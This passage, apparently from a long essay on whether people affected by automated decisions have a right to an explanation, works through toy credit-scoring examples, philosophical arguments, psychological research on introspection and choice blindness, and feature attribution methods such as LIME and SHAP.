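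- If the institution distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that leaves them unable to learn how to comply.
- If it distributes important benefits, rougher explanations are acceptable, as long as they leave applicants equally well placed.

She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, so a bank might have to give up a network that can't be summarized accurately. That could hurt borrowers as well as the bank because, as she says, complex and accurate models can help distribute benefits fairly. The amount of harm depends on how much accuracy a simpler model would lose.

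### Published rules and a human appeal

A less burdensome arrangement would be to publish the rules and let anyone who is refused appeal to a person. Much of what Vredenburgh asks for already resembles this, since her explanations are general descriptions of rules, and she says that an explanation can't overturn a decision without an appeals process.

With the toy formula, this arrangement would work very well. The applicant could calculate the score of 7, see that the missed payment made the difference, and appeal if the bank had recorded it by mistake. The bank could also publish its reasons for subtracting three points.

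People can contest a decision less effectively if they can't tell which fact counted against them. In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to walk, speak or care for himself, and his mother Carmen wanted him to move into her apartment. The manager of her building used CrimSAFE, a program that checks prospective tenants for criminal records. It reported a disqualifying record without identifying it, and the manager turned Mikhail down. He had never been convicted of a crime. A person made the final decision and could have changed it, but neither the manager nor the family knew which record to dispute.

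The Red Cross refused an Arkansas woman a job because a background check by the company ChoicePoint included a drug charge against an Illinois woman with the same name. She could see the error, but ChoicePoint said it couldn't change the sources it drew on. At least ten other companies had also reported false information about her. A proper appeal and a duty to correct the data would have helped her far more than further explanation.

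The bank could also let a reviewer ignore the score and decide again from the full file. If this were free, quick and open to everyone, applicants wouldn't need to know what had gone wrong before asking for a review. A review might even be better than an explanation for contesting a decision, because the reviewer could consider a hospital stay that the formula ignores. But it wouldn't help applicants plan, since their next application would go back to the model. It would also cost the bank much of what it saved by automating. If the bank responded by accepting only appeals that gave grounds, applicants would need an explanation to find those grounds.

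Published rules and a human appeal can replace an individual explanation when the rules are simple enough for people to apply to themselves. People can't do that with a network of 10,000 weights, so a bank that used one would at least have to tell each applicant which facts mattered most in its decision.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from the consent that companies seek before using personal data. People can't meaningfully consent without knowing roughly what they are agreeing to, so informed consent already includes a right to some explanation in advance. But a system that keeps learning from new data may do things that nobody could have described when the customer clicked "accept".

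Kim and Routledge conclude that consent in these cases is more like the start of a relationship than a finished transaction. By asking for consent, the company invites the customer to trust it to follow the rules in situations neither can foresee. The customer needs some evidence that this trust is reasonable, and the company can provide it by being ready to explain itself later. They derive two rights from this.

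The first is a right to a remedial explanation, for people the system has harmed or wronged. In 2019 Jamie Hansson and her husband both applied for an Apple Card. His credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it didn't base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge argue that someone in her position needs to know what happened in order to work out who should put it right, and that a genuine apology includes an explanation.

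The other is a right to an updating explanation, which people can ask for even if nothing has gone wrong. The comparison is with a patient whose tissue a surgeon has removed. If researchers later find an unexpected use for the tissue, the patient should be able to refuse. Likewise, a customer who trusted a company last year needs to know what it has done since then before deciding whether to stay. The right also covers people who have only supplied training data, for example by picking out traffic lights to prove to a website that they are human.

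For a simple weighted formula, they suggest multiplying each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, then reporting the largest results. Suppose the toy bank's average applicant earns €40,000 and has five years of credit history and no missed payments, for a score of 13. Compared with this average, the refused applicant loses 2 points on income, 1 on history and 3 on the missed payment, which explains the full difference between 13 and the applicant's score of 7. The letter would list the missed payment first and income second. Income didn't appear under the American method, which compares the applicant with people who only just passed, so even an honest bank with a one-line formula has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

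The argument from trust gives the right much less support where an institution doesn't need consent, as Kim and Routledge acknowledge. Courts, tax offices and welfare agencies don't ask permission, and they make some of the decisions that people most need explained. Consent also means little when an applicant urgently needs the money. Kim and Routledge suggest that a government agency could receive explanations on the public's behalf, much as a drug regulator reassures patients, though they admit that such a public right may stretch the analogy with informed consent. Vredenburgh's argument supplies most of the missing support, because it is strongest for institutions that people can't refuse to deal with.

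One reason for the assurance to be an explanation is that customers may need to know what the company did with their own data to decide whether to withdraw it. An independent audit or a promise of compensation might make the company just as trustworthy, but neither would give customers this information. Kim and Routledge expect explanations only to help customers see when their trust is misplaced, not to reform companies that depend on surveillance and manipulation.

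### Acting on a decision and making sense of it

Another defence of the right is based on autonomy. People can use information to exercise practical agency, by carrying out plans that reflect their values, and cognitive agency, by forming their own view of the important things that happen to them.

On this account, a person has a practical claim to information about a system if it has restricted what they can do in an important part of life and the information would help them correct or reduce the damage. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is supposed to judge people by things they are responsible for. The Arkansas woman's case met all these conditions. Once she knew that quick automated checks confused her with other people, she could warn the next employer or supply a more careful report herself.

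Cognitive agency can support a claim to an explanation even when the person can't act on it. Carmen Arroyo eventually learned why the building's management had rejected her son, but too late for it to help. She still had an interest in knowing that the system had counted old, withdrawn charges against a man who could no longer care for himself. A kind lie can wrong someone for the same reason, even if the truth would not have changed what they did.

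Challenging a decision and understanding it call for different amounts of detail. Houston's school district refused to correct errors in teachers' performance scores because rerunning the analysis could have changed everyone else's. A teacher who wanted to challenge a dismissal needed enough technical information to find the error, while one who only wanted to understand it needed a frank account of how the scores worked and of the district's refusal to fix them.

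One objection to this defence is that it would justify far too many explanations, because algorithms affect almost everything people do. Its supporters reply that claims to an explanation can be outweighed and apply only to significant parts of life, which excludes song recommendations and probably most advertising. Another objection is that few people would use the information. Supporters reply that doctors must inform patients about a recommended treatment even though few patients refuse it.

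The medical comparison is convincing when the information is true. The cognitive claim is unusually vulnerable to false explanations, because someone who never acts on an explanation will never discover that it was wrong. A comforting but false explanation could leave Carmen Arroyo feeling that she understood what had happened. But she has a claim to an accurate understanding, so a deployer that can't offer one should admit it.

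### Power over a whole community

Lazar's argument about legitimate power, described earlier, mainly supports a duty to the community as a whole. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk develops this public side of the case for explanation and gives a reason to be wary of individual explanations: "empowering subjection is still subjection." Some American authorities, for example, use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. If it told parents what they would have to change to keep their child, the advice might be to turn up to appointments on time, but it might also be to give up alcohol or move house. The parents would gain a way to keep the child, but they would have little choice except to obey. The state would gain power over how they live, through instructions whose reasons they couldn't examine.

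Even the toy bank has some of this power. It can tell the refused applicant either to earn €15,000 more or to wait three years, and its choice may influence what the applicant does over the next few years.

Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole to the public by explaining why they set it up, what it is designed to achieve and who gains or loses from it. Citizens could then object to the system itself instead of only learning how to meet its criteria.

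The parents in Pamuk's example would still want to know how to keep their child. Without the advice, they would still be subject to the agency but would have to guess what it wanted. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation helps people achieve more. A public justification therefore seems best as an addition to individual explanations, and some of the danger would disappear if the agency offered several options and gave reasons for each. Pamuk is also writing about governments. A private bank doesn't act in the public's name, although a regulator could demand a similar account from it.

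### A justification in place of an explanation

Some philosophers and lawyers would keep a right for affected people but change what it entitles them to. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that what matters to people subject to automated decisions, including loan applicants, is a justification, not an explanation. Their view is close to Hadfield's, described earlier.

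Babic and colleagues argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. But everybody could understand a simple, public rule for allocating donated organs, and still nobody should trust it if it marked down anyone who drives a red sports car, even if it were otherwise fair.

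Babic and colleagues model their proposal on appeal courts. An appeal judge examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's written decision are sound, and doesn't normally investigate what actually motivated the trial judge. A deployer would likewise have to give good reasons for a decision, even if it worked them out afterwards. Babic and colleagues want people to write these justifications because they doubt that software should choose between competing values. They don't settle exactly when a deployer owes someone a justification. A patient refused scarce medical care has a strong claim to one, while automated share trades don't need individual justifications. For decisions in between, people might have to apply for one.

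A more ambitious version of this view holds that justifications can do everything explanations are supposed to do. One point in its favour is that models often rely on stand-ins for what matters. An applicant who learns that a postcode lowered an estimate can't tell whether the refusal was right without also knowing what the postcode stands for. The same problem arises in Vredenburgh's example of credit scores in hiring.

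The ambitious version is less persuasive about planning. Its supporters say an applicant only has to meet reasonable standards, because a loan officer who follows those standards will overrule the model whenever it departs from them. But if the software decides alone, or the officer approves whatever it recommends, an applicant who relies on the published standards could work for years towards a target that doesn't affect the decision.

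Two examples that Babic and Cohen used earlier against Hadfield also weaken the appeal court comparison. The pilot flying behind still needs the leader's actual reason, and a court that reviewed the racist judge's sentences one at a time would uphold them all.

Babic and colleagues can answer the second example, because they allow a justification to depend on the overall pattern of results. They imagine a queue for organs in which 50 older White patients in poor health all come before 50 younger Black patients in good health. It is hard to see what could justify this order to the Black patient in position 57. But somebody has to collect the cases to see the pattern, so this kind of justification relies on outcome audits. It does not help the pilot, or an applicant who wants to know what to change.

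### One letter with both

The bank can both explain and justify its decision. Suppose its network estimates that the applicant has an 84% chance of repaying, and the bank requires 90%. Staff delete the missed payment from a copy of the file, run the network again and get 93%. They can now truthfully write in the letter that the missed payment made the difference. This is a causal explanation, and the bank can get it only by testing the network.

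The rest of the letter has to come from people. To justify the cutoff, the bank could say that it earns €1,000 on a loan of this size if the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on average if the borrower doesn't. If *p* is the chance of repayment, then:

expected profit = 1,000 × *p* − 9,000 × (1 − *p*)

With a 90% chance of repayment, the bank expects to break even, and with an 84% chance, it expects to lose €600. The bank could add that in older records, about 84% of borrowers with an 84% estimate repaid, and that it counts missed payments because they are often a sign of money trouble.

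Now suppose the applicant missed the payment because a payment company's computers failed that day. The letter contains everything they need for a good appeal, because they know which fact decided the matter and what the bank inferred from it, and can show that the inference was wrong. If the letter gave only the cause, they would have to guess why a missed payment matters, and if it gave only the justification, they would read a sensible defence of cautious lending without learning that the computer failure had led to the refusal.

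Every reason in the combined letter is the bank's, not the network's. The critics are right about that, but the letter also meets several of their objections. Taylor's objection that machines have no reasons doesn't apply to it, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' worry that a program feels no pressure to decide well is weaker when a credit committee must defend its cutoff in writing. The burden on the bank remains, although the bank can write most of the justification once and send it to everybody.

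It also doesn't help if the bank can't obtain a reliable causal explanation, and the defenders disagree about what the bank should do then. Babic and colleagues favour simple models where they work well enough, but would otherwise let the bank keep a reliable network and send only its justification. On Vredenburgh's view, the bank should stop using the network if credit is an entitlement and applicants can't learn how to qualify for it.

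## Whether people explain their decisions better than machines do

A bank that gave up its network could hand the decisions back to loan officers. Refused applicants would then get an explanation only if the officers could explain their decisions, and psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people are worse at this than they believe.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such evidence to argue that human decisions are opaque too, and that society should ask no more of software than the ordinary reasons it accepts from people. They think the law should include a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that some proposals demand more from software than any person could supply.

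### One standard for people and machines

Zerilli and colleagues criticize a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. A loan officer would fail this test, because the officer can report that an applicant looked like a poor risk but not how that impression formed. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one, and a refusal letter is unlikely to mention the applicant's appearance.

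Judges follow stricter procedures than loan officers, but they aren't fully transparent either. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of psychological research which concluded that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge who has already decided what would be fair may search the precedents for support. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe. Even when a judge states how much weight each factor deserved, nobody can observe how the judge arrived at those weights.

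Officials explain a decision in a few sentences that name the decisive consideration and defend it. Zerilli and colleagues think this is enough for most purposes, and that more detail can make an explanation worse. They want software to provide something similar, such as how much each factor counted. In an example they borrow, a car insurer tells a driver that they would have got the cheapest rate if they had done no more than 10% of their driving at night.

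Three experiments described in Bonezzi (2022) suggest that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. This could be prejudice or good sense. One possible justification is that a single program can decide about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court also binds a whole country, and that high stakes call for more transparency from whoever is deciding. Another possible justification is that officials who decide badly risk dismissal or disgrace, while a program doesn't. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them to decide badly, and a program has no such motives. But a bank that uses a program does have motives, and it can choose a harsh or careless rule to save money.

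Zerilli and colleagues concede that they would probably accept a stricter standard for software if it could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because otherwise there would be little reason to use it.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosophical basis for the single standard comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting and explaining what something does. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, one ignores the material and asks how the parts work together, as when repairing a chainsaw with a diagram. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and goals.

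Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. It is far easier to predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by calculating the flow of electrons through it or working through millions of lines of code. An opponent who assumes this can rank the 20 or 30 available moves from best to worst and expect the computer to choose one of the top few. People make sense of each other in the same way. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, it helps to learn that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, while a record of every neuron in her brain would only make her decision harder to understand.

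In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often enough to judge whether a machine's decision was justified. This contradicts the claim that reasons suit people while machines need causal explanations. On Zerilli's view, something in the network plays the part that a belief plays in explaining a person, and an explanation may treat it as a belief if doing so works, though Zerilli doesn't think the network literally believes anything.

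For Zerilli, it works if the explanation is short enough to understand and lets people predict what the system would do with other inputs. The predictions must be clearly better than chance, and no worse than those that people can make from an official's stated reasons. Suppose a parole network has in effect learned this rule:

- If the offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high.
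- Otherwise the risk is low.

Anyone who knows this "belief" can predict that an 18-year-old whose offence rates 7 will count as low-risk, and can object to it. If the network had instead learned to associate crime with being Hispanic and having a sibling convicted over union picketing, a prisoner could challenge the score in court without seeing the network's weights. Some real systems are almost this simple in effect. One American risk tool used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

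Zerilli admits that the network's goal is trivial, since it amounts to little more than assigning risk scores. Most of the explanation for a decision therefore comes from the network's beliefs. The goal of avoiding bad loans is the same for every applicant, so explaining why one was refused and another accepted requires a belief, such as one about missed payments.

It is less clear what talk of beliefs adds. "Missed payments lower the estimate" is as short as "the network believes that people who miss payments are risky", and it supports the same predictions. Zerilli accepts that explanations without mental vocabulary work just as well if they are brief and accurate. He therefore disagrees less than it seems with those who want causal explanations, since he rejects the demand for a complete account of the mechanism but does not object to citing a factor that made a difference to the decision.

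A false explanation can also give good predictions. Zerilli imagines a parole network that doesn't use race but does use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with it. An explanation that cited race would be misleading, yet Zerilli thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. It might help a campaigner looking for unequal treatment, but a prisoner who relied on it in an appeal would be wrongly claiming that the network used race as an input.

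Zerilli does think some cases need a deeper explanation. Engineers need one to repair a fault, and reviewers may need one when a pattern makes no sense to them. One medical system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover than others, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Someone who knew only the system's "belief" that these patients were more likely to recover might have sent them home.

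### Whether people know what caused their decisions

In comparing AI systems with people, Zerilli conflates three claims: that people know what caused their decisions, that they give good reasons, and that others can hold them to those reasons. Experiments have supported the first claim least.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Position also affected choices in a similar survey, in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns.

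In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" was expected to make them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such tests, learning the relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They were more likely to say that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box.

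When asked directly, about a third did accept that the pairs had probably affected them. To see whether they knew this or were guessing, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who reported an influence with the number whom the pairs had probably influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who have learned a pair answer "Tide", against 10 out of 100 who haven't. That suggests the pair influenced about 10 people. If 24 people report an influence, the ratio is 240%. The actual ratios ran from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more people reported one than had probably been influenced.

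People also cite factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Readers who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect.

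Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain what they did by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by looking inward. A stranger could do this equally well. This would also explain why people are sometimes right, since according to Nisbett and Wilson, reports are accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible.

A missed payment is an obvious reason to refuse a loan, so a loan officer who cites one is probably telling the truth. But people's explanations are likely to be least reliable about the influences that a rejected applicant has most reason to complain about. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected this judgement, and insisted that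 the accent had made them dislike him. A job interviewer who dislikes a candidate could make the same mistake and sincerely report that the candidate communicated badly.

In the choice blindness experiments reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph as the chosen one, and asked people to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed participants weren't just afraid to mention something odd.

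*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect with jam and tea. After participants picked a favourite, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers and had them taste or smell their supposed choice again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit or the teas smelled of mango and Pernod.

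*Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions. It notes that in earlier experiments many people missed the switch even when researchers took attention and engagement into account. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected a result they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action.

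### From stockings to official decisions

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They were, however, no better than the participants at predicting which influences would matter. In one experiment, most people who watched a film out of focus correctly reported that the poor focus hadn't affected their ratings. But 55% of those who watched it beside a noisy power saw wrongly thought that the noise had lowered at least one rating.

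Critics soon questioned the statistics as well. They reanalyzed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes, contrary to the original interpretation. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it at all.

A more recent paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and argues that only the process is a proper object of introspection. Suppose a shopper says they picked the right-hand stockings because those seemed softest. This could be an accurate report of the shopper's thinking, even if it leaves out that the stockings seemed softest only because the shopper examined them last.

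This is a fair defence of the shopper, but it is less reassuring to someone who has been refused a loan. The loan officer may truthfully say that the applicant seemed unreliable. If the applicant seemed unreliable because of an accent, the officer has given a true reason but left out the cause that matters, and the applicant needs to know both.

The experiments also involve choices very unlike a careful official decision. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs of stockings, so a trivial influence could decide the choice. An official often has written criteria, a file and time to think. If a bank's rule is to refuse everyone who scores under 10, an officer who applies it to a score of 7 knows why the applicant failed. None of these experiments shows that such an officer would be mistaken about the reason.

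The problem returns when officials have discretion. An officer who has to weigh income, credit history, a missed payment and a hospital stay may know which facts came up without knowing how much each one counted. Zerilli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can handle only three or four relationships at a time. The evidence about judges and news coverage also suggests that professional training doesn't remove hidden influences, though it doesn't establish how often the reasons in a judgment are false. It seems reasonable to trust officials' accounts of decisions that follow clear rules, and to be more sceptical of their accounts of decisions based on a general impression.

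### Whether people give good reasons

People can give good reasons for a decision without knowing what caused it. A loan officer can defend a refusal and reconsider it, which is a clear advantage over a scoring model. The bank's staff can make up for some of the model's disadvantage by writing a justification themselves.

A machine's explanation can still help people recognise a bad reason. Zerilli describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. LIME, which approximates a model around a single case, revealed this. Anyone can see that snow is a poor reason to call a dog a wolf, even though the classifier could not have defended or withdrawn that reason.

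However, when someone gives a good reason for a decision, that is little evidence that the reason led to it. In the face experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made with as much emotion, detail and confidence as choices they had made. Committees don't necessarily solve this problem, even though their members have to justify their views to each other. Empty justifications can sway people, whether a person or a computer gives them. Zerilli and colleagues mention an experiment in which saying "because I have to make copies" helped people jump a photocopier queue.

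By 2017 this research had entered the debate about AI. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, told an audience in Sydney that people decide first and come up with an explanation when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports that he expected machine learning to work similarly, with one system trained to find answers and another to explain them. He gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan and blames a lack of collateral. Whether a person or a machine made the decision, the applicant can't tell if the real reason was skin colour. Norvig thought explanations were good to have, but he also wanted people to check many decisions together.

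The experiments don't support the claim that people always decide first and invent the reasons later, so Norvig's summary is too sweeping if that is what it means. His point about the loan doesn't depend on that claim, because even an officer who usually knows their own reasons can lie, and the applicant can't tell from a single plausible letter whether they did.

### Whether others can hold people to their reasons

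People can also make a stated reason true by acting on it later. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter rejects a candidate for lack of experience and then favours another who has just as little, colleagues will object. The recruiter therefore has a motive to apply the stated reason from then on, even if something else caused the first rejection.

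Peters finds support in later choice blindness experiments. When researchers asked people to choose between the same faces again, those they had tricked tended to pick the face they had defended over the one they had first preferred. In another experiment, people rated a political statement, and the researchers then misled some of them into thinking they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended that view. Their attitudes were still shifted toward it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. These experiments make people look ignorant of their own reasons, but they also suggest that people go on to act on the reasons they give.

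When deployers use a second model to explain a black-box model, the second model has no influence over the first. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, while the model that explains it cites age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who cited age would at least be under pressure to use it next time. Peters fears that people who receive reasons from software will assume it is under the same pressure and trust it more than they should.

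This kind of commitment helps people plan more than it helps them contest a decision. If an officer promises that three more years of credit history will be enough, that promise is valuable as long as the officer keeps it, whatever caused the original refusal. But an applicant who wants to overturn the refusal needs to know its actual cause. Commitment can even make matters worse, because an officer who hides a prejudice behind a bad but respectable reason may go on to apply that reason to everybody.

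Peters's evidence that people generally keep to the reasons they give is also rather thin. Part of it is that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency. That may be good evidence about friends and colleagues, who see each other every day, but a refused applicant sees only one decision and can't check the officer's other files. The judge in Babic and Cohen's example could go years citing a lack of remorse only against Black defendants before anyone compared the sentences. Peters expects the effect to be strongest where professionals check each other's work, as in medicine and the courts, and claims only that human explanations are sometimes more reliable than machine ones. Peters knew of no study that had directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

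Banks can make commitments too. If a bank tells an applicant that three more years will be enough, it can keep that promise by overruling or retraining its network. Peters deliberately compares one person with one automated system and leaves aside combinations of people and systems. But the combination is what matters to the applicant, because the promise comes from the bank. A law could require the bank to keep its promise for a fixed period, which might make that promise more dependable than one from an officer who could change jobs.

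Language models also complicate the contrast, because the same system can state a reason and make the next decision. Within one conversation, a model's earlier text is part of its input, so a stated reason can influence its later decisions. That influence disappears in a new conversation unless the deployer supplies the earlier text. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that written reasoning often rationalises choices that researchers have reversed, but that finding doesn't show whether a model will keep to a reason once it has stated it. Researchers could test this by letting a model reject an application because of a two-year gap in employment, then seeing how it treats fifty other applicants with similar gaps, both in the same conversation and in new ones.

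### Where machines should meet a higher standard

Even if people and machines explain their decisions equally badly, there may be good reasons to ask more of machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) identify two situations that justify a double standard.

Explaining a machine's decision by its beliefs and goals, known as taking the intentional stance, can leave out a design fault that caused a bad decision. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. This explanation is brief and accurate enough, but it omits the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which is what engineers most needed to know.

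Design explanations can matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, it would be wrong to say they swear because they want to insult people. But scientists usually can't trace a person's decision to the wiring of their brain, whereas engineers can inspect an algorithm and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control brings extra responsibility. They also note that people have a right to privacy, which may protect them from forms of inspection that are acceptable for software.

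The argument is convincing, but it is mostly about what a deployer should know, not what the deployer should tell the affected person. Suppose a fault in the bank's software records an applicant's income as zero. To contest the refusal, the applicant only needs to be told that the system treated them as having no income. The bank has to find the fault, or it will refuse the next applicant for the same reason.

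The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, whose "reasons" people can't express in ordinary terms even when nothing is broken. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, using 1,200 numbers for the colours of the pixels. One of its decisive features might be:

(*x*₁⁷ × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅) ÷ *x*₂³

It may be true that the network would have labelled the picture a dog if one pixel had been blue, but this matches no everyday belief about dogs and won't help anyone predict the network's answer for the next picture. In such a case Zerilli's approach fails by its own standard, and the only explanation left is a description of the network's design.

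Credit decisions are easier to explain than decisions about pictures, because applicants already understand what income and missed payments mean. A network may still combine these inputs in ways nobody can put into words, and describing its design would then be of little use to the applicant. If so, the higher standard is better understood as a limit on which models a bank may use than as a duty to send applicants more detail.

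Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, adds that human and machine opacity carry different risks. Human minds are opaque in similar ways to one another, and people have had a long time to learn how they tend to go wrong. Machine learning systems vary with their data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill worries that they could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, and that they could pose the larger dangers some researchers fear from advanced AI.

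Zerilli and colleagues expect bias in software to be easier to correct than human prejudice, which is often tied to emotion and can survive evidence against it. They may be right, but somebody has to find the bias first. A lawyer who suspects a loan officer of racism knows roughly what to look for. A neural network might penalise some combination of shopping habits and phone settings that happens to pick out applicants of one race, and neither the lawyer nor the bank would think to check for it.

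## Whether true explanations of machine decisions can be had

A lawyer who suspects that a bank's network penalises some odd combination of shopping habits and phone settings needs an explanation that is faithful, not just plausible. So does the bank, if a court orders it to describe the procedure it actually applied. Whether they can get one depends largely on the system. A scoring model turns a table of facts about an applicant into a number, and researchers have developed many methods for dividing that number among the facts. A language model that screens job applications can also write out its reasoning, which seems like an easier way to get an explanation.

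### Dividing a score among its inputs

LIME, the feature attribution method described earlier, approximates the model with a simple weighted sum for inputs close to one applicant's, and reports the weights. SHAP, probably the most widely used method of this kind, uses Shapley values from game theory.

Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €40,000 and has six years of credit history and 0.5 missed payments. The toy formula gives this applicant 8 + 6 − 1.5 = 12.5 points, which is 5.5 more than the refused applicant's 7. Replacing the average income with the refused applicant's €30,000 takes off 2 points, replacing six years of credit history with four takes off another 2, and replacing 0.5 missed payments with one takes off 1.5. The Shapley values are therefore −2 for income, −2 for credit history and −1.5 for missed payments.

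The order of the replacements makes no difference here, but it does when inputs interact. Suppose instead that a missed payment subtracts three points only if the credit history is shorter than five years, and compare the applicant with one person who earns €40,000, has six years of history and has never missed a payment. That person scores 14, and the applicant still scores 7. If the missed payment goes in before the shorter history, it subtracts nothing, and the shorter history then subtracts five points: two for the years and three because the missed payment now counts. In the opposite order, the history subtracts two points and the missed payment three. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order, so the values are −3.5 for credit history, −1.5 for the missed payment and −2 for income.

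Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the general formula for a model with *d* inputs. The share of input *j* is the sum, over every set *J* of other inputs, of:

[|*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! ÷ *d*!] × [*v*(*J* and *j*) − *v*(*J*)]

Here |*J*| is the number of inputs in *J*, and *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *J* come before *j*.

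Under the bank's original formula, the missed payment has the smallest share of the three. Yet removing it would reverse the refusal, while raising either income or credit history to the average would leave the applicant at 9. Both statements are true because they answer different questions, and there are others the applicant might ask:

| Question | Income | Credit history | Missed payment | Ranked first |
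|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does one more unit (€10,000, a year, a missed payment) add? | 2 | 1 | −3 | Missed payment |
| How many points did this entry contribute? | 6 | 4 | −3 | Income |
| How far did it move the score from the average? | −2 | −2 | −1.5 | Income and history, tied |
| What change to it alone would reverse the refusal? | €15,000 more | Three more years | One fewer | No ranking |

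LIME is meant to answer the question in the top row, and SHAP the one about the average. The choice of average matters too. In the earlier example from Kim and Routledge, the missed payment came first when the comparison was with the average applicant. Naming "the main reason" in a letter therefore requires choosing both a question and a comparison group.

### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods for explaining model predictions. Of these, 21 said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

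The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. Their explanations differed more for 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 facts each, than for American defendants described by seven. They also differed at least as much for a neural network as for a simpler statistical model trained on the same records.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, since methods for answering different questions should give different answers. But the people choosing between methods often didn't know which question they needed to ask. In a follow-up survey, 86% of the responses about how to settle a disagreement came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. The "main reason" a bank gives an applicant could therefore depend on which method its analyst prefers.

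### What anyone can infer from a share

An applicant who reads that credit history lowered their score by two points will probably conclude that a longer history would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be worthless. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate contributions from each input, each input's share depends only on its own contribution.

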